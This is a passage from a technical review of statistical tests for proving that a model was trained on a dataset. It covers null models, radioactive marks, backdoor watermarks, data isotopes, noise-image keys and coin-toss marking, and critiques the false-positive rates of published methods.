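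(correct answers with a favoured habit − correct answers with its opposite) / all problems.

Many models that weren't trained on the dataset also prefer double quotation marks, so a positive score is weak evidence by itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained 100 null models for each of two experiments, one with a Llama model and one with a Qwen model. The null models had the same architecture, training problems and training budget as the suspect models, but different random seeds. Half were trained on ordinary grades, and half on grades that favoured unrelated decoy habits. The highest null-model score was 1.15% in the Llama experiment and 1.50% in the Qwen experiment.

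They then tested eight models trained on the altered grades, four in each experiment. All eight beat every null model, so each had a p-value of 1/101, just under 1%. In both experiments, the weakest trained model beat the best null model by more than five percentage points, but any lead would have given the same p-value because the formula uses only ranks. Only a larger pool of null models could have lowered it.

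Because half the null models are of each kind, the guarantee is slightly weaker than 1/101. An honest suspect that learned from ordinary grades is exchangeable with the 50 null models that did the same, but may not be with the decoy group. To beat all 100, it must beat those 50, which has a probability of at most 1/51, so its false-positive rate is at most about 2%.

Li and colleagues also tested 40 honest models from other families and flagged none. The 20 controls in the Llama experiment all came from one Qwen model, and the 20 in the Qwen experiment all came from one Llama model. If the base model largely determines these habits, they tried only two independent cases, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78%, rather than the 7.2% calculated above. The highest control in the Llama experiment scored 1.00%, not far below the cutoff of 1.15%. All 40 also had the same training problems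 and recipe as the suspects, so the experiments don't show how a model that other people trained would score.

Even this limited check required about 20 million graded answers to train the 100 null models in the Llama experiment, compared with 200,000 for a single model. Li and colleagues chose the favoured habits deliberately. If they had tossed a coin for each of the four habits, they could have calculated a p-value from the tosses without any null models, but the p-value could not have been below 1/16 because there are only 16 possible outcomes.

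### What a single reference model adds

A dataset owner with only one null model can still use it to improve the score. Some texts are easy for any language model to predict, so a test based only on the suspect model may wrongly flag them as training data. Subtracting a text's log-probability under the null model from its log-probability under the suspect model largely removes this effect.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the controlled study of OLMo 2, measured how much the choice of reference matters. For each of 4,832 matched pairs of new texts, the experimenters tossed a coin to decide which text to insert once into the training data. They then used four kinds of reference to try to tell the inserted texts from their partners.

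| Reference model | AUC | Inserted texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual: the same training run without the inserted texts | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Retrained: the same data as the counterfactual in a different random order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The developer's checkpoint from before the final training stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None | 0.519 | 1.4% |

The last row uses the text's average log-probability. The best score without a reference reached an AUC of 0.566 and detected 1.6%. The retrained model was almost as good as the exact counterfactual, which no outsider could have. This was also true for whole collections, where a paired test with 80% power needed 13 pairs with the exact counterfactual, 14 with the retrained model and 87 with the earlier checkpoint. Dividing each text's score by an estimate of its standard error raised single-text detection to 8.8%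 with the exact counterfactual and 8.1% with the retrained model.

The retrained reference had the developer's own data mixture. Someone who has to guess the mixture would do worse.

The study also shows that a pool of such retrained models could be misleading. On texts that neither run had seen, two runs with different data orders differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The 0.042 rise in papers that the experimenters never inserted, apparently due to similar papers, is more than five times that standard deviation. If an author's null models differ only in their random seeds, and an honest developer has trained on other papers in the author's field, the developer's model would probably look like an extreme outlier.

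The cutoff should come from a measured null rather than standard statistical tables. The standardised score looks like an ordinary z-score, but the usual 1% cutoff of 2.33 would have flagged 48% of the texts that the experimenters held out. They therefore ranked each tested text against 3,865 held-out texts, using the p-value formula with texts in place of models. This ranking works only if the held-out texts are comparable to the tested ones. When the experimenters took groups of 13 papers that they had never inserted into the training data and compared them with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, they wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

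### One proxy, or none

Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, also rely on a single reference, for image classifiers. The owner first finds the pictures that are hardest to classify, up to about 1% of the whole collection in their experiments. She alters them slightly to widen the difference in loss between a proxy model trained with them and a proxy trained without them. After publishing the altered pictures, she computes for each one

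gap = loss under the proxy trained without it − loss under the suspect.

If the gap is above a cutoff τ, she concludes that the developer used the picture. Zhu and colleagues say she can adjust τ to balance false positives against misses, but they give no rule for choosing τ to meet a given significance level. With one null model, the rank formula can't give a p-value below 1/2, because one honest model can't show how much honest models differ.

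The alterations may also bias the gap against honest developers. They are designed partly to raise the loss of the proxy trained without the pictures, and the owner appears to use that same proxy for the comparison. They weren't designed to raise an honest suspect's loss, so its loss may be lower than the proxy's, which would produce a positive gap. The owner can correct for this by treating the proxy as part of the score, computing the average gap for the suspect and for 99 further null models, and ranking the suspect among them. The null models would still have to resemble the suspect.

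Training 99 more models is feasible for a small classifier but impractical for a large image generator. Qiao and colleagues report training times of about two minutes on CIFAR-10, so 99 models would take a little over three hours. Łapacz and colleagues estimate that imitating one image generator with 1.5 billion parameters takes more than 1,500 hours on an A100 GPU, so 99 null models would take about 17 years on a single GPU. Their method, which estimates the share of a dataset that a developer used, takes 42.5 minutes for 1,000 pictures.

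It saves this time by using generated variations of the owner's pictures in place of null models. The method treats the scores of her real pictures as a mixture,

scores of her pictures = π × scores of used pictures + (1 − π) × scores of unused pictures,

where π is the share that the developer used. The generated pictures supply the distribution for unused ones, and a standard estimator finds π. So the method does have a null, but it consists of other pictures scored on the same model. It is only as good as the match between generated pictures and unused real ones.

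That match is imperfect. When the researchers skipped the step that gives her real pictures the same fine detail as the generated ones, the estimates were systematically too high when the true share was small, which hurts a developer who used little or nothing. Even with the step included, the estimator that was off by six percentage points on one image generator was off by about 22 on another. Real held-out pictures would have cut that error to about seven. The variations also had to come from a different type of generator than the suspect. Variations from the same type resembled training data when tested on the suspect, which made the estimates much worse.

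Łapacz and colleagues didn't test a true share of zero. They could have done so with ImageNet's validation pictures, which none of the five generators were trained on, and this would have given a false-positive rate for ImageNet pictures. To get a rate for her own pictures, the photographer would have to run the method on generators that weren't trained on them. Those generators would be null models, which the method was designed to avoid.

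## Marking an image dataset with secret keys

If the photographer marks new pictures before releasing them, she doesn't have to look for null models. Suppose she is about to publish a labelled collection of coastal photographs. She can choose a mark at random, hide it in some of the pictures, and later check whether a classifier responds to it. The mark has to survive training, however. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) point out in *Radioactive data* that a classifier doesn't learn to detect an ordinary image watermark that doesn't help predict the category.

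### A random direction in the weights

Their solution is to use a mark that helps the classifier. A typical image classifier turns each picture into a list of d numbers, called features, and scores each category by multiplying the features by that category's weights and adding up the results. For each category, the owner draws a random direction in the d-dimensional space of features. To mark lighthouse pictures, for example, she changes the pixels of some of them very slightly so that their features shift in the direction she drew for lighthouses. A classifier can use this shift to recognise the pictures, so training turns its weights for "lighthouse" towards that direction.

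An owner who can see the weights measures the cosine of the angle between them and her direction. If the classifier is independent of her draw, the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d, whatever the weights are. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, and the probability of a cosine of 0.2 or more is about 2.5 in a million. The reasoning is the same as in the rank lemma, except that every possible direction is a candidate. The owner computes one p-value for each category and combines them with Fisher's method, which is standard for independent p-values.

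Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With marks on 1% of the pictures, the p-value for a classifier trained from scratch was about 10⁻⁴. Two public classifiers that had not been trained on the marks had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, both unsurprising if the null hypothesis is true.

An owner who sees only the classifier's outputs gets much weaker evidence. She can compare its loss on marked and unmarked pictures, but this revealed the marks only when at least 20% of the training pictures carried them. With fewer, the classifier did better on the unmarked pictures, so a classifier trained without marked pictures would not show a gap of zero. Assuming that it would is an error that favours the developer here.

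She can also train a copy of the classifier to imitate its class probabilities and examine the copy's weights. When 2% of the original training pictures were marked, the p-value was just under 10⁻³, and with 1% marked it was about 0.03. These p-values are valid only if she trains the copy on unmarked pictures, because otherwise the copy could learn her marks from her own queries. The method also needs full class probabilities and very many queries.

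### Triggers and a margin

Backdoor watermarks, the kind that *CertDW* checks for, have a much more visible effect because the trigger makes the classifier predict the target category. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add such a trigger to 10% of the images and relabel them as the target category.

For the test, the owner takes 100 pictures from other categories and submits each one with and without the trigger. Let P_w be the probability that the classifier gives to the target category with the trigger, and P_b the probability without it. She runs a paired t-test of

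null hypothesis: P_w = P_b + τ, alternative: P_w > P_b + τ,

where the margin τ is 0.2 in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, the trigger raised the probability by between 0.93 and 0.99 in classifiers trained on the marked data, and the p-values ranged from 10⁻⁵⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶³. In honest classifiers the change was around 0.001 or less, and p was 1.

As in dataset inference, this null hypothesis is about how one classifier responds to one trigger, not about training. Yet Li and colleagues say that the owner can claim the model was trained on her data "if and only if" the test rejects it. Suppose the photographer's trigger is a bright spot with rays, and her target category is "lighthouse". A classifier that was not trained on her pictures might still respond to the spot as it would to a lamp. Say the spot raises the probability of "lighthouse" by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from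 picture to picture. With 100 pictures, the standard error is 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors above the margin and p is about 0.007. With 1,000 pictures, p falls below 10⁻¹⁴.

The trigger does raise the probability by more than 0.2, so the t-test correctly rejects. The significance level accounts only for chance in the choice of test pictures, not for the share of honest classifiers that respond to the trigger. With enough test pictures, the false-positive rate is that share, whether it is 0.1% or 30%, and the owner can learn it only from null models. The 0.2 margin prevents rejections due to small responses, but Li and colleagues don't show that honest classifiers stay below it.

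Their theorem covers only detection, giving the success rate the trigger needs for the test to reject. For example, if the classifier gives unmarked pictures less than a 10% probability of being in the target category, the trigger has to work on about 38% of the 100 pictures at a 5% significance level. For honest models, they rely on experiments, in which every p-value was 1. In one experiment, on data about scientific collaboration networks, the trigger raised the target's probability in an honest model by about 0.1, which is half of the margin.

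Sablayrolles and colleagues had already seen a trigger fail in this way. They blended a pattern of random noise into the pictures of one category, and the trained classifier responded to it. But the classifier also responded to any other noise of the same type, so its response was not evidence that the developer had used pictures with their pattern.

When the service returns only labels, Li and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test, which works with ranks. They advise choosing a target category near the middle of the list, because the test may miss a copied dataset if the category's number is very low or very high. The numbers are assigned arbitrarily to categories such as "frog" and "truck", so a test whose power depends on them is hard to interpret.

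### One mark against another

*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a mark for people who post pictures but don't control the labels. A photographer would blend a faint second image, such as a cartoon cat, into some of her lighthouse pictures. A classifier trained on them may learn to associate the cat with lighthouses. Adding the cat to a picture of a fishing boat may then raise the classifier's probability for "lighthouse" from, say, 0.01 to 0.1, though it won't change the predicted label.

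A mark can shift a classifier's probabilities even if the classifier was never trained on it, so Wenger and colleagues compare pictures carrying the owner's mark with the same pictures carrying a mark the owner never published. They run a paired t-test on 250 pictures, repeat it five times, and conclude that the classifier was trained on the owner's marked pictures if more than 60% of the rounds have a p-value below 0.1.

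This is a fairer comparison, but the null hypothesis is now that the two marks have the same average effect on the classifier. Two different images rarely have exactly the same effect, and 250 pictures are enough to detect a small difference. If the owner had chosen between the marks by tossing a coin, the published mark would have the larger effect half the time, even on a classifier that wasn't trained on her dataset. Repeating the test doesn't help, because all five rounds use the same two marks and the same classifier. To get a p-value of 0.01, she could draw her mark at random from 100 images and check whether it has the largest effect, as in the rank lemma.

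Their measured false-positive rate was zero on three of the four datasets and 40% on the fourth, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. These figures probably understate the true rate. They measured it by swapping the marks and counting how often the outside mark appeared to be the one used in training. But the classifiers had been trained on the owner's mark, so the outside mark had to beat one that the classifier had already learned. If a classifier had been trained on neither mark, neither would have that advantage.

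### Noise images with random labels

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) uses a mark whose effect on honest classifiers can be calculated. The owner creates several noise images by choosing every pixel value at random, and for each image she draws a label at random from all the categories. Each image and its label form a key, which she never publishes. Later she sends the noise images to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the labels she drew.

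A developer's model can learn these labels only from something in the published pictures. Publishing copies of the noise images with their labels would be simplest, but a developer would easily notice them, so Bouaziz and colleagues use gradient matching, a technique from research on attacks that corrupt training data. The gradient of a training example is the direction of weight change that raises the model's loss on that example most quickly, and training moves the weights the opposite way.

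Suppose one of the noise images has the label "jellyfish". The owner trains a classifier of her own and computes the gradient for that noise image and label. She then takes ordinary pictures of jellyfish and adjusts their pixels, by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, to maximise

cos(gradient of the key, combined gradient of the altered jellyfish pictures).

When the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the altered pictures also moves the model towards calling the noise image a jellyfish. The altered pictures keep their correct labels. While adjusting the pixels, the owner repeatedly applies augmentations (random crops, flips and colour changes like those developers use in training) so that the effect is more likely to survive them. In the main experiments she alters 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 pictures.

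The test uses the classifier's top k labels. If it has C categories, each key matches an honest classifier with probability

k/C,

because the top k labels are a fixed list and the owner drew the key's label independently of it. With K keys, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with K trials and probability k/C, which gives the p-value.

A classifier that was not trained on the marked dataset may well treat all noise images alike. Suppose it ranks "jellyfish" first for every noise image, followed by the same nine labels each time. With 1,000 categories, the first key's label has a 1% chance of being among those ten. The second key's label has the same chance, independently of the first, because the two labels were drawn separately. The binomial calculation therefore holds however the classifier treats noise.

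It would fail if she had picked the labels by hand, because she might choose "jellyfish" for a speckled image and a classifier not trained on her dataset might match it. It would also fail if she had drawn one label for all ten keys. A classifier that responds to all noise images the same way would then match either none of them or all ten, the latter with probability 1%. A backdoor watermark has the second problem even if the owner draws its target category at random, because she makes only one random choice. She could rank all 1,000 categories by how much the trigger raises each one's score, but the target would come first by chance once in 1,000 times. Stamping the trigger on more test pictures can't lower that p-value.

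Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, apply the same binomial test to a marked model instead of a marked dataset. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect model was obtained independently of the secret key, which is what the calculation requires. This is more exact than the version in Bouaziz and colleagues, that the model "was not trained on the signed dataset". Poursiami and colleagues also checked the calculation with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, using unmarked models and keys unrelated to the model's own mark. With 50 keys and ten categories, a rule that requires 11 matches has an exact false-positive rate of 0.935%. They measured 0.925% on handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing.

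### Ten keys and a thousand categories

Bouaziz and colleagues use ten keys and the top ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so each key has a 1% chance of matching an honest classifier. The chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

and the chance of two or more is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43%.

Their stated rule is to accuse a developer if the share of keys that match is at least 0.1, and they give its theoretical false-positive rate as 0.4%. With ten keys, one match is enough to accuse under this rule, and the false-positive rate is 9.6%. The 0.4% fits a rule that requires more than one match. An owner who followed the written rule would accuse honest developers more than 20 times as often as she expected.

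The distinction does not affect their main result. The owner and the developer both trained a DeiT-small, a type of vision transformer, with the same augmentations, and on average 8.75 of the ten keys matched. Nine matches have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ under the null hypothesis. The test needs only ten queries, one for each key, while the boundary test in dataset inference could take 30,000.

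The p-value they report is even smaller, 10⁻⁵⁹·⁶, because it combines the results from four trained models. The averages fit three models with nine matches and one with eight, and combining those four results with Fisher's method gives exactly the reported p-value. But an owner usually has one suspect model, for which the relevant p-value is 10⁻¹⁷. Fisher's method also assumes that the four results would be independent for models not trained on the dataset, and they would not be if all four models were tested with the same keys, as they appear to have been.

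### The comparison with earlier marks

With the same budget of 0.1% of the pictures, Bouaziz and colleagues compared their method with two backdoor watermarks and with data isotopes:

| Mark | Classifier's accuracy on new pictures | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | – | – |
| Backdoor, original labels | 64.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, changed labels | 63.7% | 0% | 0% |
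| Data isotopes | 63.0% | 53% | 20% |
| Data Taggants | 64.2% | 100% | 0% |

The backdoor marks were unlikely to work with so few altered pictures, since Li and colleagues had altered a share of their data 100 times as large. The comparison shows that Data Taggants can work with far fewer altered pictures, but not that it would beat a backdoor watermark applied to 10% of a dataset. The 0% in the last column is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate because it comes from only four runs, so the case for a low rate depends on the binomial calculation.

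The same experiments also give a reason to distrust the test with a margin. As Bouaziz and colleagues lowered the margin τ, the p-value for the classifier trained without the marked data fell below that for the classifier trained on it. The trigger apparently had too few pictures for the second classifier to learn much from them, so the test was detecting other differences in how the two classifiers responded to the trigger. An owner who chose a smaller margin to gain statistical power could have accused the honest developer and cleared the dishonest one.

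### When the developer trains differently

The owner computes her changes on her own classifier, but the developer may use a different type of model or different augmentations. The table shows the average number of matching keys out of ten. The "simple" augmentation recipe only flips, resizes and crops the pictures, while the "heavy" one also blurs them, changes their colours and mixes pictures together. ResNets are an older type of image classifier than vision transformers such as DeiT, and work quite differently.

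| Owner's model and recipe | Developer's model and recipe | Matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, simple | DeiT-small, simple | 10.0 |
| DeiT-small, heavy | DeiT-small, heavy | 8.75 |
| DeiT-small, simple | DeiT-small, heavy | 3.25 |
| DeiT-small, heavy | DeiT-small, simple | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, simple | ResNet-34, heavy | 6.25 |
| ResNet-18, simple | DeiT-small, heavy | 1.0 |
| DeiT-tiny, simple | ResNet-50, heavy | 1.25 |

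The marks often survive a combined change of model size and training recipe within a model family, though not reliably, but they mostly don't survive a change of family. When the owner used a ResNet-18 and the developer a DeiT-small, every run produced exactly one match. All of those runs would count as detections under the rule as written, but none would under the rule that fits the 0.4%. One match is not much evidence, since a classifier that wasn't trained on the marked dataset matches at least one key 9.6% of the time. Bouaziz and colleagues call the method robust "even in this worst-case scenario", but these results don't support that for a change of family.

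The method was more robust to changes in the data. When the owner marked only half of ImageNet's categories and the developer trained on all of them, an average of 6.25 keys still matched. In a similar experiment where the developer also discarded a fifth of the owner's pictures, the average was 7.25. Training for 800 passes over the data instead of 100 made little difference. But when the owner altered only 0.01% of the dataset, about 128 pictures, the average fell to 0.5 matching keys.

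All of these failures favour the developer. A different architecture reduces the test's power but can't raise its false-positive rate, because the 1% rate is set by the owner's random draws. If the test relied on null models instead, a wrong guess about the architecture could lead to a false accusation.

A developer may also try to find the altered pictures and remove them. Standard detectors of corrupted training data did little better than guessing. But some of the altered pictures show faint patterns, and a clustering program grouped many of them together. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with enough resources might find them by inspecting such groups by eye.

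The photographer can only draw labels from categories she has photographed, because she needs jellyfish pictures to alter if she is to teach a classifier that a noise image is a jellyfish. If she draws from M categories, the top k labels of a classifier that wasn't trained on her pictures might all be among those M, so the chance of a match is as high as k/M. In the half-ImageNet experiment, the right upper limit is therefore 10/500, or 2% per key, instead of 1%, though the difference is unimportant with 6.25 matches. But if the photographer has only lighthouses, fishing boats and three other coastal categories, a top-ten list could contain all five, which would guarantee a match whether or not the classifier was trained on her pictures. She would have to use the top label alone, with a chance of up to 20% per key. She also has to know before she publishes which categories the developer's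 classifier will use.

### Keeping the best ten of twenty keys

In these experiments, the owner generates 20 keys, computes the altered pictures for each, and keeps the ten keys whose gradients she matched best. Bouaziz and colleagues don't discuss whether this selection affects the false-positive rate, but it might. The calculation of that rate assumes that every label is an independent random draw. The original 20 labels are drawn that way, but which ten she keeps depends on her own classifier.

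Suppose her classifier tends to label noise as "jellyfish", and keys with that label are easier to match. The selection then favours that label. An honest developer who trained a similar model on similar photographs may have a classifier with the same tendency, and it would match the surviving keys more than 1% of the time without any training on her pictures. The selection could instead favour labels that honest developers' classifiers rarely give to noise, which would make false accusations rarer. Nobody seems to have measured which happens.

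The owner can put a limit on the damage without knowing. However she chooses the ten keys, they can't have more matches than the full set of 20, and the 20 labels really are independent random draws. So she can use the binomial distribution for 20 keys as an upper limit:

| Matches among the ten kept keys | P-value if the selection is harmless | Upper limit for any selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 18.2% |
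| 2 | 0.43% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.10% |
| 9 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Nine matches are strong evidence against the developer even after allowing for the selection. With two, the real false-positive rate could be four times the stated one and above a significance level of 1%. The owner can avoid this problem by choosing which noise images to keep before she draws their labels, or by drawing ten keys and keeping them all.

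### False positives in the marks of 2026

Most dataset marks published in 2026 come without such a calculation. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February, lists a low false-positive rate as one of its four requirements. The owner stamps a trigger on 1% of the pictures and gives them two target labels in a fixed ratio, such as 20% "cat" and 80% "deer". A classifier trained on them should give pictures with the trigger those two labels in roughly the same ratio.

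When the service returns only labels, Wang and colleagues compute one p-value for whether the answers are target labels and another for whether they have the right ratio. They accuse the developer if the smaller p-value is below 0.05. Even if both p-values were valid, this rule could accuse honest developers up to 10% of the time, because it gives the owner two chances. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule relaxes the threshold, but say it never produced a false positive in their tests.

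Those tests used honest classifiers and unrelated triggers on three image datasets, and every p-value was 0.99 or higher. If the null hypothesis described honest classifiers exactly, their p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values this close to 1 mean the classifiers were far from being accused, which is more reassuring than knowing only that none were. But the tests covered just two trigger designs and three datasets. Even if all six combinations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 39%. The target labels also came from fixed positions in the list of categories instead of being chosen at random, so the owner could not use the choice of labels to calculate a false-positive rate.

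Wang and colleagues also report that Data Taggants fails on CIFAR-10 when the service returns only labels, with p-values above 0.05. In one of these experiments, the developer trained with added noise to protect privacy, and the classifier gave the right label for about 40% of the keys. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so each key has a 10% chance of matching the top label of a classifier that wasn't trained on the marked dataset. Even with only ten keys, four matches would give a p-value of 0.013 under the binomial test. The reported failure therefore seems to come from using a different test, although 40% is far below the match rate Data Taggants achieved on ImageNet in its best setting.

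Hypothesis tests on predicted probabilities are also still used. *X-Mark* (2026), which marks medical images, checks whether a hidden pattern makes the suspect model misclassify them. *ArmSSL* (2026), which marks a pre-trained model rather than a dataset, uses a paired t-test with a margin τ. It repeats the claim that the suspect model derives from the owner's model "if and only if" the test rejects the null hypothesis.

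*VICTOR*, the test for video datasets, comes closer to a guarantee because it includes a random choice. The owner adds faint noise to copies of her videos and finds the videos whose predictions change most. She randomly draws two sets of these, then publishes the noisy versions of the first set and the originals of the second. Later, she runs the suspect model on both versions of each video and subtracts the probability it gives the correct category for the noisy version from the probability it gives for the original. These differences should be similar in the two sets if the model wasn't trained on the published videos, and smaller in the first set if it was.

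However, the test does not use the random draw to compute its p-value. It takes the average difference in the second set, limits it to between −0.05 and 0.05, and uses a Wilcoxon test at the 1% level to check whether the differences in the first set are lower than this value. This can produce a false positive when a few videos have much larger differences than the rest. Suppose that, with an honest classifier, both sets have a difference of 0.01 for nine videos in ten and 0.31 for the tenth. The average is 0.04, so 90% of the videos in the first set are below it. With 100 videos, the Wilcoxon test would reject with a p-value far under 0.01, although the differences are the same in both sets.

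The researchers noticed that a few large differences could cause false positives, so they limited the average to 0.05, but the example stays within that limit. They measured the false-positive rate by checking ten published versions of a dataset against ten honest classifiers, which gives 100 pairings but only ten classifiers. Even if none of ten independent classifiers were falsely accused, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 26%. If the owner applied the swap test to her two sets of videos, she would get an exact p-value from her own draw and wouldn't have to rely on the Wilcoxon test or the honest classifiers.

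## Marking by random choice among versions

The noise-image keys only work if the owner can guess which categories the developer's classifier will use. The photographer's first test, with ten coin tosses, needed no such guess. Huang and colleagues designed it to work with any kind of model, and several tests for text use the same idea. In all of them, the owner makes several versions that she would be equally happy to publish, publishes one at random, and keeps the rest secret.

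By the rank lemma, the random draw alone limits the false-positive rate, even if one version is better than the others. But the test has more power when the versions are equally good. Suppose every classifier is much more confident about the brighter of two lighthouse pictures, and a coin flip determines which one is published. The published picture then scores higher whenever it is the brighter one, which happens half the time, and a small effect of training won't change the result.

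### Two opposite marks and a coin

For each picture x, Huang and colleagues compute a faint pattern δ and make the versions x + δ and x − δ. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 10 steps on a scale of 255. Within that limit, they look for the pattern that makes a public image classifier process the two versions as differently as possible. This difference makes it easier to tell later which version a model was trained on. The owner doesn't need to know how the developer will label the picture or what kind of model he will train.

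Later, the owner scores each version, and any membership score will do. For classifiers, Huang and colleagues send the model 16 randomly altered copies of each version and average its answers. The lower the entropy of that average, the higher the score. If the owner knows the correct category, she can use a variant that also rewards correct answers. If the model returns only labels, she uses the share of the 16 copies that gets each label in place of a probability. The published version wins if it scores higher than its unpublished twin. A tie counts as a loss, which can only help the developer.

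A score that is poor at separating training pictures from other pictures can still work here, because the owner only compares two versions of the same picture. If the model is independent of her tosses, the number of wins among N pairs is binomial with probability 1/2, as in the first test. With 1,000 pairs, she needs 527 wins to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level and 538 at the 1% level.

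### Why she can't keep checking the p-value

Testing 1,000 pairs at 32 queries each takes 32,000 queries, so the owner would like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on testing privacy guarantees, explains that it is hard to fix a sample size in advance because the ideal size varies greatly from case to case. A sample that is too small can give an inconclusive or false result, so experimenters often use samples 100 times larger than necessary.

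If the owner computes the binomial p-value after every pair and stops once it falls to 5% or less, her probability of accusing an honest developer can exceed 5%, because each check adds another chance of a false accusation. Five wins in the first five pairs have a p-value of 1/32, so she accuses him at that point with probability 3.1%. If she doesn't, she can still accuse him at seven wins out of eight, nine out of 11, ten out of 13, and so on. The probability that she has accused him rises to 5.1% after eight pairs, 6.3% after 11 and 9.9% after 18. With an unlimited supply of pairs, she would eventually accuse every honest developer.

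Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) traces them back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's classical test doesn't suit the photographer, because she would have to know in advance how often the published version wins when the developer has used her data. Huang and colleagues instead estimate N′, the number of wins she would find if she queried all N pairs. She draws pairs in random order, without repeating any, and after each one computes an interval for N′ such that

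Pr[ any of the intervals misses N′ ] ≤ α.

An ordinary confidence interval limits the probability of missing the true value only for one check at a time fixed in advance. The intervals used here instead come from a method Waudby-Smith and Ramdas published in 2020. In a simple version, the owner first gives equal weight to every possible value of N′ from 0 to N. After each pair, she updates the weights by Bayes' rule and drops a value from the interval once its weight falls to α times its starting weight.

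This works because the ratio of the true value's starting weight to its current weight begins at 1 and is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The owner therefore drops the true value with probability at most α, however often she looks.

She stops and accuses the developer when the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold T. For an honest developer, this can happen only if an interval misses N′ or if N′ itself is at least T by luck, so

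FPR ≤ α + Pr[ N′ ≥ T ].

Huang and colleagues set α to 2.5% and choose T to keep the last term at or below 2.5% as well, using a general inequality for binomial tails:

( e^(2T/N − 1) / (2T/N)^(2T/N) )^(N/2) ≤ 0.025.

With 1,000 pairs, T is 562. If the photographer starts with equal weights and wins every comparison, she can stop after 11 pairs. The invalid shortcut would have let her stop after five.

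The inequality is looser than it needs to be. For a model that wasn't trained on the pictures, N′ is exactly binomial, so a threshold of 532 would meet the 2.5% limit. The difference matters most for small collections. With 50 pictures, the inequality requires 40 wins, which such a model reaches about once in 84,000 tries, while a single binomial test at the 5% level requires 32. If training makes the published version win 70% of the time, the binomial test on all 50 pairs has an 86% chance of detecting it, and the sequential test has at most about a 10% chance. An owner with few pictures is better off querying every pair and computing one p-value at the end.

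### Results on classifiers

Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on three standard datasets, with 10% of the training pictures marked. At a false-positive limit of 5%, they detected the marks in all 20 runs on each dataset. The table gives the average number of pairs they queried before stopping.

| Dataset | Marked pictures | Pairs queried: probabilities and category known | Pairs queried: labels only, category unknown | Accuracy lost through marking |
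|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 2,325 | 0.05 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 95 | 300 | 0.76 points |
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 140 | 670 | 0.16 points |

These tests would cost between about $5 and $112 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price quoted for a commercial image service. Tests on CIFAR-10 need the most queries because classifiers trained on it memorise their training pictures least.

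For the same reason, CIFAR-10 also needs the largest share of marked data. When only labels were available and the category was unknown, Huang and colleagues detected the marks in eight of 20 runs with 1% of the training pictures marked, in 11 with 2% and in 19 with 5%. On the other two datasets, 1% was enough for all 20 runs. With 1% marked, the radioactive marks of Sablayrolles and colleagues succeeded in only one run on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, even though that test had full access to the weights.

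Huang and colleagues also compared their test with a backdoor watermark that uses a margin. With marks on 1% of CIFAR-100, the watermark test detected training in none of 20 runs at a margin of 0.25 and in 19 at a margin of 0.20. The coin-toss test doesn't require the owner to choose a margin.

The coin-toss test produced no false positives in 20 runs where the developer had used none of the marked pictures. Those runs alone are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 14%, so the assurance that the rate is low comes from the coin tosses.

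*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes a competing method, tested the original code on CIFAR-100 with fewer marks. Detection was still 100% with 1% of the data marked, but at 0.1% it dropped to 20% with class probabilities and 5% with labels only. The latter is no better than the false-positive rate that the default settings allow. Marking 0.1% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures gives 50 marked pictures, and at that size the threshold of 40 wins wastes most of the test's power. Some of the failure may come from the stopping rule rather than a lack of memorisation.

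### A developer who trains less

A developer who suspects that the data contains marks can try to make the model memorise less. One way is early stopping, where training ends after fewer passes over the data. Another is differentially private training, which adds random noise to every training step. Huang and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the pictures marked. The last four columns give the number of detections in 20 runs.

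| Training | Accuracy | Category known, probabilities | Category known, labels only | Category unknown, probabilities | Category unknown, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 80 passes | 74.3% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped after 40 passes | 69.2% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped after 20 passes | 67.1% | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Private, noise 0.001 | 70.0% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Private, noise 0.002 | 64.1% | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
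| Private, noise 0.003 | 59.3% | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

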